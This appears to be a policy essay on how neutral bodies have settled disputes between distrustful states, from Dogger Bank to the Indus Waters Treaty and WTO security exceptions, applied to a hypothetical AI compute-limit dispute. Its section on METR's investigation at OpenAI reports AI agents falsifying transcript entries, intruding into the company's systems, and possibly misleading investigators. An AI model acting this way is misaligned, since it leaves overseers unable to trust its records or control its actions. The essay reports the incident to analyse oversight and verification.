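No neutral body has ruled on a compute limit, so the evidence comes from older technical disputes between parties that distrusted each other. The table lists those disputes, including two in which no outsider could rule. The time given for each runs from the event itself or the first formal step, such as a request for a ruling or an official accusation, to the result.

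| Dispute | Question | Who decided | Time | Did the losing side accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904–05 | Why a Russian fleet fired on British trawlers, and who was to blame | Five admirals | 3 months | Yes |
| Baglihar, 2005–07 | Whether an Indian dam met treaty limits | One engineer | 25 months | Yes |
| Kishenganga, 2010–13 | Whether India could divert a river and flush a reservoir | Seven arbitrators | 43 months | Yes |
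| Kishenganga and Ratle, since 2016 | Whether the designs of two plants meet treaty limits | Five arbitrators and, separately, one engineer | 10 years so far | No |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Who released nerve gas in a Syrian town | A joint UN-OPCW team | Almost 7 months | No |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Whether it had declared all its plutonium | 35 governments, on inspectors' evidence | 11 months | No |
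| Iran, 2019–25 | Whether it had hidden nuclear material | 35 governments, on inspectors' evidence | 6 years | No |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Whether a Soviet radar stood where a treaty forbade it | Nobody | 6 years | Yes, by admission |
| 9M729 missile, 2013–19 | Whether a Russian missile could fly more than 500 km | Nobody | 6 years, without a result | No |

### Dogger Bank

In October 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia sent its Baltic fleet to the Far East. One night in the North Sea, the fleet's last division mistook about thirty British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them for ten to twelve minutes. The shells killed two fishermen, injured six and sank a boat. Britain was Japan's ally, and many people expected it to go to war with Russia.

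France suggested a commission of inquiry, a procedure governments had created at The Hague in 1899. Such a commission normally established the facts and left the governments to decide how to respond. Britain and Russia also asked theirs to assign responsibility and blame. Its members were five admirals, one each from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, the two governments signed their agreement on November 25, 1904, and the commission finished on February 26, 1905.

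The evidence came mostly from witnesses. The fishermen testified that their boats had carried the proper lights. Another Russian division had passed the same boats earlier that night, lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on. Shells had also hit the Russian cruiser Aurora, which led the commissioners to suspect that the fleet had mistaken one of its own ships for the enemy.

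The full text of their findings appears in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905). The majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was not justifiable and that the Russian admiral was responsible. The Russian commissioner disagreed about the torpedo boats. The majority said it lacked the evidence to explain why the ships had kept firing to port. All five agreed that the admiral had done everything he could to spare boats he recognised as trawlers, and that nothing in the report discredited his military ability or humanity.

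Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000. The Spectator (1905) interpreted the outcome as a verdict against the admiral, but Russia could point to the report's sentence about his humanity. The payment was not much of a concession. Two weeks before the report, Russia's agents had denied responsibility but offered to compensate the victims, according to the Press Association's *North Sea Commission*. The inquiry gave both governments a dignified way to settle, which at least one of them was already prepared to do.

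### Two rulings that India and Pakistan accepted

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 reserves most of the water of three western rivers for Pakistan. India may build hydroelectric plants on them, but the treaty restricts the designs so that India cannot hold back or release too much water. In the treaty's first 45 years, neither country used its neutral engineer or its court of arbitration.

In January 2005, Pakistan asked the World Bank to appoint an engineer to examine Baglihar, a large Indian plant on the Chenab river. The bank took four months to appoint Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer, and he took another 21 months to decide. He relied largely on India's design, estimates of future floods and engineering practice elsewhere. For example, he found from a survey of 13,000 spillways around the world that 89% of the very large ones had gates, as India's did.

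The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) reviews his six rulings. He accepted India's estimate of the largest flood, its use of gates and, for the most part, the level of those gates. He lowered the top of the dam by 1.5 metres and raised the turbine intake by 3 metres. He considered both countries' figures wrong for pondage, the water a plant may store to match demand for electricity, and reduced India's from 37.5 million cubic metres to 32.56 million.

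Both governments accepted the decision and claimed to have won. The Indian Embassy in the US announced in *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* (2007) that Lafitte had upheld the overall design. Business Recorder reported a Pakistani minister's press conference on the same decision under the headline *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007). An American diplomatic cable published by Dawn was closer to the Indian version, describing the design as largely intact and India as ready to finish the dam within a year.

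The procedure may have helped. Lafitte showed both sides a draft before his final meeting with them in November 2006. According to Rediff (2007), the draft favoured India and Pakistan objected strongly, so he postponed the final decision. Pakistan's foreign office later called that decision binding. Pakistan also had no other recourse. According to Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project*, it could have continued to arbitration only if Lafitte had classified part of the case as a legal dispute, which he had not done.

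The decision settled what India could build at Baglihar, but the dispute over the treaty's meaning continued. Lafitte had also decided that India could lower the reservoir every year to flush out sediment, which he regarded as maintenance. India could even go below the "dead storage" level, the level below which water is not used to generate power. Pakistan thought this gave India too much control over the river, and in May 2010 it raised the same issue before a court of arbitration in a case about another plant, Kishenganga.

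That court ruled the other way. India may not lower a reservoir below dead storage except in an unforeseen emergency, and a build-up of sediment is not one. But the court exempted plants already operating and those under construction whose designs Pakistan had not opposed, so India could still lower Baglihar's reservoir below dead storage. The court rejected India's request to let the answer depend on the conditions at each site.

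Pakistan also objected that the plant would divert water from one tributary into another. The court allowed the diversion if India left at least 9 cubic metres a second in the original river, or the whole flow when the river carried less than that. While the case was pending, the court had let India continue most of the construction but barred permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent the river from returning to its course. The court issued that order three and a half months after Pakistan applied for it, more than three times the length of the example run.

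Both governments took part to the end, and India completed the plant. But the Baglihar decision suggests that one ruling on B's synthetic data might not give A and B a shared rule. They could accept the ruling but disagree about how broadly it applied, and the next panel could reach the opposite conclusion.

### India's rejection of the next court

Pakistan had other objections to Kishenganga's design and similar ones to Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. This time the two countries could not agree on who should decide. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration and India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank paused both requests and urged the governments to settle the matter themselves. They didn't, and in October 2022 the bank let both proceedings go ahead.

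India has never appeared before the court, arguing that the World Bank set it up in breach of the treaty. The court has five members instead of seven because India has not filled its two seats. In July 2023 the court unanimously decided that it was competent to hear the case, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights*.

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed terrorists backed by Pakistan, which denied any role. India then placed the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The court continued without India. It issued a general interpretation of the design limits in August 2025 and supplemented it with a further ruling in May 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026).

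The Court of Arbitration had also held a three-day hearing in April on whether the treaty was still in force, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On August 31 it ruled unanimously that none of India's grounds justified the suspension. Khaleej Times' *India rejects tribunal decision on India-Pakistan water sharing treaty* (2026) reported that the court also barred India from raising the dam wall and power intake at Ratle above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which is due by July 2027.

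India rejected the ruling the same day. The Tribune's *‘Illegal body’: India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters Treaty ruling* reports the government's insistence that the court's pronouncements will not affect its projects. In late 2026 the court therefore considers the treaty fully in force, while India considers it suspended. The expert's decision, if it arrives on time, will come almost eleven years after India asked for one.

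The treaty's procedure had not changed since India took part in the Kishenganga case, so it alone cannot explain why India accepted one court and rejected the next. By the second case, relations with Pakistan were much worse. The stakes were also higher, because a ruling on what the design limits mean in general affects every plant that India has yet to build, and Pakistan counts 49 planned on the Chenab alone. In Maggi and Staiger's trade models, governments fight harder when a ruling sets a precedent. Concern about precedent would fit India's rejection of the second court, but this motive is only a guess, since India's stated objection is to the court's jurisdiction.

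### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. When reports of new attacks followed, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, sent a fact-finding mission. The mission could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who had used it.

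In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create a joint UN-OPCW team that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's main ally, voted in favour. Over the next two years, the team attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State.

Its most important case was the release of the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017. Investigators considered the town too dangerous to visit, so they worked from samples, witness interviews, videos and photographs of the crater. They found that impurities in the sarin matched the chemistry of the Syrian government's old stockpile. On October 26 they reported that they were confident Syria was responsible.

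Syria denied it, and Russia criticized the team's methods, especially the decision not to visit the site and the gaps in the record of who had handled the samples. These criticisms were reasonable, but the chemical match did not depend on visiting the site. Two days before the report, Russia had already vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, saying it wanted to read the findings first. It vetoed extensions twice more in November, and the team ceased to exist.

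The OPCW's member states then moved the job to a forum where no country has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Syria refused to cooperate with the team. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for using nerve gas. Bashar al-Assad's government never accepted a finding against it. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, Syria's new leaders invited the inspectors in and promised to help them.

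Other governments did not wait for these rulings. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the joint team reported. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria within a week of an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. The new team did not attribute that attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023.

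In 2016 the joint team blamed Syria for chlorine attacks, but this did not deter the Syrian air force from using sarin in 2017. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without attribution, so this does not prove that attribution is useless. But in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions based on the 2016 findings, so in terms of the deterrence condition, Syria faced a fairly high t and an S close to zero.

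### North Korea and Iran

At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors establish the facts and a board of 35 governments decides whether those facts amount to a breach. The board is a political council, so its findings are less neutral than those of Lafitte or the Kishenganga court.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples at the plant, and chemical analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The United States then gave the agency satellite photographs of two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. The waste would have shown how much plutonium the plant had made. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect the sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites, and in March it announced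 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence. That October the two governments agreed to freeze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and put off the disputed inspections for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors never established how much plutonium it had in 1993.

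The inspectors had nonetheless done well. They caught a false declaration within months and the board acted quickly, but the finding could not secure access for inspectors. Negotiation produced the eight-year freeze, although the United States might not have negotiated without the finding.

The finding against Iran in June 2025 took much longer. Inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020, and Iran never gave explanations they considered credible. The board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. Iran called the resolution political and responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, the one at Isfahan that inspectors have still not seen. After the Israeli and American attacks that month, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The finding concerned nuclear work done mostly two decades earlier, and the events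 that followed left inspectors knowing less about Iran's current programme than before.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar placed otherwise might guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing northeast across Soviet land. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

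Both sides agreed on the radar's location but disputed its purpose, and the treaty's joint commission could not settle the question because each side controlled its own delegation. In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished building. The visitors doubted that the radar could direct a missile defence, which complicated the Reagan administration's case but did not end the dispute. The United States then made clear that it would not sign a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a violation.

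A panel could probably have answered the legal question by 1985, but it is much less clear that the Soviet Union would have obeyed. It gave way after its leadership changed and when it wanted another agreement, and a ruling against it would not have brought about either of these.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation, accused it publicly in 2014, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and over a short distance from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range, much as B could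 split one forbidden run into two permitted ones.

Russia first denied having the missile, then acknowledged the 9M729 and said it could fly only 480 km. In January 2019 it exhibited a launcher and a canister, but not the missile. The United States did not attend, because seeing a canister could not establish the missile's range. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its joint commission had not resolved the dispute. Russia also made accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

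A neutral body might have been more useful here than in the Krasnoyarsk case, because the main question was factual. Engineers with access to a missile could have measured its fuel tank and estimated its range. America's NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018, five years after the first complaint, and they relied mainly on American intelligence. An independent measurement could have persuaded them sooner. But if the missile did break the treaty, Russia had a strong reason to keep the engineers away from it.

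### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The nearest equivalent for AI systems is an investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. It was fact-finding rather than adjudication, because nobody asked the investigators whether OpenAI had broken a law or a commitment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

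OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On July 29 they agreed on seven questions, including what the AI agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and asked for one of the questions, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The researchers planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six. They published their report on August 26. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models.

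The researchers began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check that set for completeness, the researchers picked 100 random messages from a board the agents had used and searched for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Inspectors could test B's logs similarly by sampling records from network taps and looking for the matching entries. If the inspectors owned the taps, their test would be stronger than the researchers', because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

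Two other problems in the investigation would also arise in a dispute over compute. First, the three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Second, the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. A panel examining B's logs would usually ask whether B had altered them, but it might also have to ask whether B's AI systems had done so without B's knowledge.

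The mandate left out much of what a regulator would want to know:

- earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good

METR has argued for inquiries into root causes and remedies as well, and acknowledges that these inquiries could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

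OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than Anthropic obtained when it gave METR access in October. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

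A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. That seems right for an inquiry meant to hold a company to account. The two opposing governments at Dogger Bank wrote the questions together, whereas OpenAI was itself under investigation and negotiated the questions with investigators who needed its permission to enter. California's attorney general did not need permission to serve a subpoena.

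### Disputes that never reach a neutral body

Governments choose many of the disputes they submit, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how they would respond to rulings in the disputes they withhold. Suppose there are 40 minor disputes and 60 major ones, and the losing government would accept 90% of rulings on minor disputes but only 20% on major ones. If governments submit 30 of the minor disputes and 5 of the major ones, they accept 28 of the 35 rulings, or 80%. If they then had to submit the other 65 disputes, they would accept only 20 of those rulings, or 31%.

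The numbers are invented, but the historical cases show the same pattern. Russia, India and Pakistan all took part in the proceedings whose results they accepted. Syria, North Korea, Iran and, since 2016, India rejected findings by bodies they regarded as illegitimate or biased. Taking part may make a government more willing to accept a ruling, or only governments that can accept losing may take part. Both are probably true, but there are too few cases to tell.

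Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments settle many easy disputes before anyone rules on them, so those that reach an expert may be harder than the average complaint. India and Pakistan, for example, settled their dispute over the Salal dam by agreement in 1978. But some of the hardest disputes never reach an expert. Work on an Indian barrage at Wullar Lake has reportedly been suspended since 1987 without a ruling. Statistics on rulings would leave out both disputes.

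A fair test of A and B would compare similar disputes with and without a neutral body, but there are very few such cases. The Krasnoyarsk dispute shows why the comparison matters. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and removed the radar without a ruling from any neutral body. If a panel had ruled against it in 1985, historians might well have credited the panel.

### What the accepted rulings had in common

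Accepted rulings were not consistently faster than rejected ones, nor did they consistently have more legal force. Russia accepted the Dogger Bank report, which took three months, and India accepted an award that took 43 months, but Syria rejected a finding that took less than seven. The Dogger Bank report also had less formal authority than the award that India rejected in August 2026.

How much a state stands to lose by accepting the outcome matters more. Russia had already offered to pay. India had to make Baglihar slightly smaller and leave some water in a river at Kishenganga, but it kept both plants. Assad would have had to admit to gassing his own population, and North Korea would have had to open sites that could show it had lied.

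The accepted rulings also gave the losing side something it could present at home as a gain. Pakistan failed to stop the Baglihar dam but could announce that the expert had ordered changes to it. The Dogger Bank commissioners blamed an admiral but added that their findings did not discredit his ability or his humanity. A body can strike this balance more easily when a case contains several questions or a quantity it can adjust. But a body that always gives each side something will sometimes give the wrong side too much.

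In all three accepted rulings, the accused state acknowledged the conduct and defended it, so both sides could argue from much of the same evidence. India had notified Pakistan of its dams, and Russia did not deny that its ships had fired. Syria, North Korea and Iran denied the central allegations against them, and inspectors had trouble reaching the sites where they could have checked those allegations. North Korea and Iran controlled access to their sites, and danger kept investigators away from Khan Shaykhun in Syria.

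The dispute over the example run could fall into either group. If B had declared the whole run and the two sides disagreed only about whether synthetic data counted, the case would resemble Baglihar. If B had hidden the reinforcement learning, it would be closer to the North Korean case, and B would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

Even in the friendlier version, a panel would have less room to compromise than Lafitte did. He could reduce India's pondage by 13% and still let it build the dam, but a training run is either above 10²⁵ FLOP or below it. The Kishenganga court avoided a similar problem by exempting the plants that India already operated. A panel could likewise rule that synthetic data counts from the next run onward. Both sides would probably claim success, since B would keep its model and A would get its rule.

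## When states refuse a neutral judge

No panel could hear a case about the example run unless A and B had accepted its authority. The two leading AI powers have each refused to appear before an international tribunal that later ruled against them. Such open refusals are uncommon. Far more often, the treaty has no clause that sends disputes to a third party, so the question of whether to appear never comes up.

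### How many treaties have a dispute clause

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) examined a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had a clause on resolving disputes. The share was below a third for environmental treaties and about twice that for human rights treaties. These figures overstate how willing states are to face a neutral judge, because a clause counts even if it only encourages friendly negotiation.

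*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper with the same title as the book, describes an earlier version of the sample. Koremenos took lists of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where UN members must register their treaties, and put them in random order. She dropped any that involved fewer than two states, were too vague for anyone to observe compliance, or merely implemented, extended or prepared for another agreement. That left 145 treaties from before 1987, including 71 economic and 25 security treaties. At least two trained coders independently answered more than 500 questions about each text. They disagreed on about 4% of the quantitative questions, and Koremenos resolved the differences with them. Other people judged what problem each treaty was meant to solve, so that those judgments could not influence how the coders read the clauses.

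The sample is of little direct use to A and B. It includes only 25 security treaties, so if half of them had a clause, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The economic treaties cover money, investment, finance and farm commodities rather than trade in general. The sample also omits informal understandings, which are all that the United States and China have on AI.

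Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, found dispute clauses more often in treaties that dealt with uncertainty, an incentive to cheat, or the risk that a government would later regret its promise. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that states delegate more to existing courts and organisations when the parties are numerous and unlike one another, but that having a superpower among the signatories makes no difference. An AI agreement would involve plenty of uncertainty and a strong incentive to cheat, so on this evidence it should be a good candidate for a dispute clause, though less so if it had only two parties.

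Koremenos also tested the idea that states use courts to fill gaps in incomplete agreements. When she measured completeness by adding up features such as length and precision, it had almost no correlation with arbitration or court clauses (−0.03). When she used a statistical technique to weight the features, the correlation was −0.45, meaning that less complete treaties were more likely to have such clauses. She considers the second measure better, but the evidence for the idea is weak because the result depends so much on which measure is used.

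In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) counted only clauses that oblige states to let a disinterested third party resolve their disputes. He found them in 20 of 100 treaties, and 12 of those 20 were bilateral investment treaties. He notes that most military agreements lack such clauses. None of the treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian nuclear arsenals let an outsider rule on compliance.

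### When losing costs more than winning brings

In an ordinary contract case the loser pays the winner, so one side's loss is the other's gain. Guzman argues that in disputes between states, a government that loses before a tribunal usually damages its reputation, which makes its next promise less credible, while the winner gains nothing equivalent. A dispute clause therefore deters some breaches but increases the two states' combined loss from each breach that still occurs.

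Let q be the amount by which the clause raises the chance of compliance, D the parties' joint loss from a breach, b the chance that a breach happens anyway, and R the reputational cost of losing the case. If both parties are equally likely to break the treaty, and signing the clause does not itself improve their reputations, Guzman's condition for including it simplifies to

qD > bR

Suppose the parties comply 80% of the time without a clause and R is 5. In a low-stakes treaty, where a breach costs them 10, the clause might raise compliance to 95%. The benefit is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and the cost is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the parties include the clause. In a high-stakes treaty, a breach might cost them 100, but harm to its reputation hardly deters a government with so much to gain from cheating. If the clause only raises compliance to 80.5%, the benefit is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 and the cost is 0.195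 × 5 ≈ 0.98, so the parties leave it out.

Guzman concludes that high stakes discourage dispute clauses, but he gives too little weight to the fact that they also make preventing a breach more valuable. In the second treaty, the clause would be worth including if it raised compliance by one percentage point. If a breach caused a loss of 1,000, as it might with a dangerous AI model, a tenth of a point would be enough. The theory therefore explains a refusal by A and B only if a ruling would have almost no effect on their behaviour, or if one of them would bear more of the loss from a ruling than the other.

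The two states will quite likely bear unequal shares of R, with most of it falling on the one that expects to be the defendant in most cases. Both must consent to a tribunal, so that state can prevent one by refusing. An unreliable tribunal also deters the state that is less likely to cheat, because it will sometimes be blamed for the other's breach. Guzman also counts it as a mistake when a tribunal reads into a treaty obligations that the parties never intended, which may be why states avoid dispute clauses in open-ended agreements.

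The investment treaties in Guzman's sample fit his theory. Tribunals under them can order a government to compensate a foreign investor, so the investor gains what the government loses. But the sample includes only eight other treaties, which makes it a weak test. Guzman is more convincing when he criticises the usual explanation, that governments want to keep control of their disputes. A dispute settlement clause does not stop them from negotiating, and many WTO disputes are settled before a ruling.

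### Secrets, strength and survival

A state may be more reluctant to accept inspection than the ruling that follows it. Coe and Vaynman think the conflict between assurance and security, discussed earlier, explains why arms control is so rare. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, and there will be nothing to adjudicate.

A neutral body could in principle narrow that gap, because A needs only the verdict, not the evidence behind it. But B has to trust that the body won't leak the evidence. Iraq had good reason to doubt this in the 1990s. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications.

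A strong state may also see little need for a judge, because it can punish a breach by itself. The trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 works this way. Officials from both sides discuss a complaint at successively higher levels. If they can't agree, the complainant may suspend its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The accused may not retaliate if it thinks the complainant acted in good faith. If it thinks otherwise, its remedy is to leave the agreement. The economist Chad Bown calculated that China bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy over two years. China maintains that it honoured the agreement. No outsider ruled on the matter, and in October 2025 the US trade representative opened its own investigation.

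Strong states do seem to accept a court, though, when they expect to be the complainant. The United States pushed hard for binding rulings when governments designed the WTO in the early 1990s, because it wanted to use them to open foreign markets. This fits Koremenos's finding about superpowers.

The hardest cases arise when a government thinks its survival is at stake. As War on the Rocks points out, some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted parity and its own vulnerability. An AI race may offer no such basis for restraint if the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. Guzman would answer that a state can always ignore a ruling, so it risks only its reputation and whatever sanctions follow. This is less reassuring if other states might treat the ruling as permission to attack.

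### Judges whom the parties can drop

Governments that refuse adjudication often say the judges are biased. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, take this worry seriously and defend what they call dependent tribunals. According to a working-paper version, *A Theory of International Adjudication*, the states in a dispute appoint a dependent tribunal's judges for that dispute alone and will not use them again if displeased. A judge who wants more work therefore has to stay close to what both parties can accept. Independent judges, who take office before the dispute arises and serve fixed terms, may follow personal ideals or the interests of other states. Posner and Yoo argue that the usual preference for independent courts rests mainly on European experience and that the evidence does not show them to be more effective.

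Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in the same law review that states create independent tribunals, whose judges they cannot replace, to make their promises more credible. They also argued that these tribunals are less free than Posner and Yoo suggest, because states decide who may bring cases, can put political pressure on them, and expect them to justify their rulings by accepted legal reasoning. They added that comparing compliance rates is risky because different tribunals hear different kinds of cases.

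One of Posner and Yoo's examples, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of judges' dependence on governments from other causes. The two governments set up the tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis. Each appoints three of the nine members, and the other three come from third countries. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, yet the tribunal resumed its work and decided thousands of claims. But American claimants collected their awards from an account that held Iranian money, so payment did not depend on Iran's goodwill. The account may explain the tribunal's success better than the method of appointing its judges.

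A and B would find a dependent panel easier to accept. If each appointed one member, the chair would decide most cases, and a chair who wanted both governments to use them again would be tempted to give each side something. Other governments might discount the panel's rulings for this reason, and rulings that don't persuade them would do little to deter violations.

### Nicaragua and the South China Sea

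A state can refuse a neutral judge most directly by withholding consent, or by trying to withdraw it when a case approaches. The United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice if it ended that acceptance. In April 1984 Nicaragua was preparing to sue over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. On April 6 the United States announced that its acceptance would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua filed three days later. The Court held the United States to the six-month notice period and took the case.

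In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice. It argued that a court was unsuited to judging a continuing armed conflict, and said it would not show sensitive intelligence to a bench that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. The Court ruled largely for Nicaragua in June 1986. By then the United States had ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and it later vetoed Security Council resolutions that called on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

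The United States has left other arrangements in the same way. In 2005 it withdrew from a protocol that let the Court hear consular disputes, after losing a case about Mexicans on death row. In 2018 it announced the end of a 1955 treaty with Iran on the day the Court used that treaty to order a partial easing of sanctions.

China's best-known refusal of arbitration concerns the South China Sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for compulsory arbitration but lets members exclude certain subjects. In 2006 China excluded several, including maritime boundaries, historic titles and military activities. The Philippines began a case in 2013 and framed its claims to avoid these exclusions. For example, it asked whether particular features were legally islands or rocks, without asking who owned them. China replied that the dispute was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused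 to take part. The tribunal ruled mostly for the Philippines in July 2016. China called the award null and void and has maintained that position since.

China also complained that a Japanese judge had appointed four of the five arbitrators. He did so because China had declined to appoint its own arbitrator or help choose the others. A state that boycotts a tribunal can make it look more one-sided than it otherwise would. India's refusal to fill its seats on the Indus court had a similar effect.

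The exclusion for military activities worked in part. The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, but it ruled on China's artificial island at Mischief Reef because China had said publicly that the construction was civilian. B could face the same difficulty if it called a data centre commercial when it bought the chips and military when inspectors asked to see them.

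### Security exceptions and the WTO's empty court

A government can also accept a court but reserve security questions for itself. How much it reserves depends on the wording of the exception. Article XXI of the GATT, now part of WTO law, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. If "it considers" governs the whole clause, each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. If it governs only "necessary", a panel can still decide whether there was an emergency.

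In the Nicaragua case, the Court had already ruled that it could decide which measures were "necessary" for essential security, because the 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua exempted such measures without the words "it considers".

A WTO panel first ruled on the GATT's security exception in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the transit of goods. It held that panels can review whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it. Russia won under that test. The United States, which was not a party, had supported Russia's view that the panel should not review the matter. In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs, finding no emergency of the required kind. The United States rejected the rulings. In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, it again insisted that each member decides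 for itself what its essential security requires.

The WTO could do little about this, because the United States had already disabled its appeals court, the Appellate Body. American officials complained that the court exceeded its deadlines, treated its own rulings as precedent and created obligations that members had never accepted. The United States began blocking every new appointment in 2017 and was still doing so in 2026. The court lost its quorum in December 2019 and its last member in November 2020. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States did this with the steel rulings. More than 50 members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

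One of these disputes concerned AI hardware. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the WTO against American export controls on advanced chips. The United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security and that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them. The complaint stalled in consultations.

China has asked neutral panels to review American security claims but denied that a tribunal could judge its own conduct at sea. The United States has urged China to obey that tribunal's 2016 award while rejecting panel rulings on American tariffs. Both governments object less to adjudication than to being the defendant, and the drafters of an AI agreement would have to plan for this. If they copied the words "it considers necessary" from the WTO's security exception, a party could probably justify any large training run, since almost any powerful model has some military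 use.

### What the two governments have said about AI

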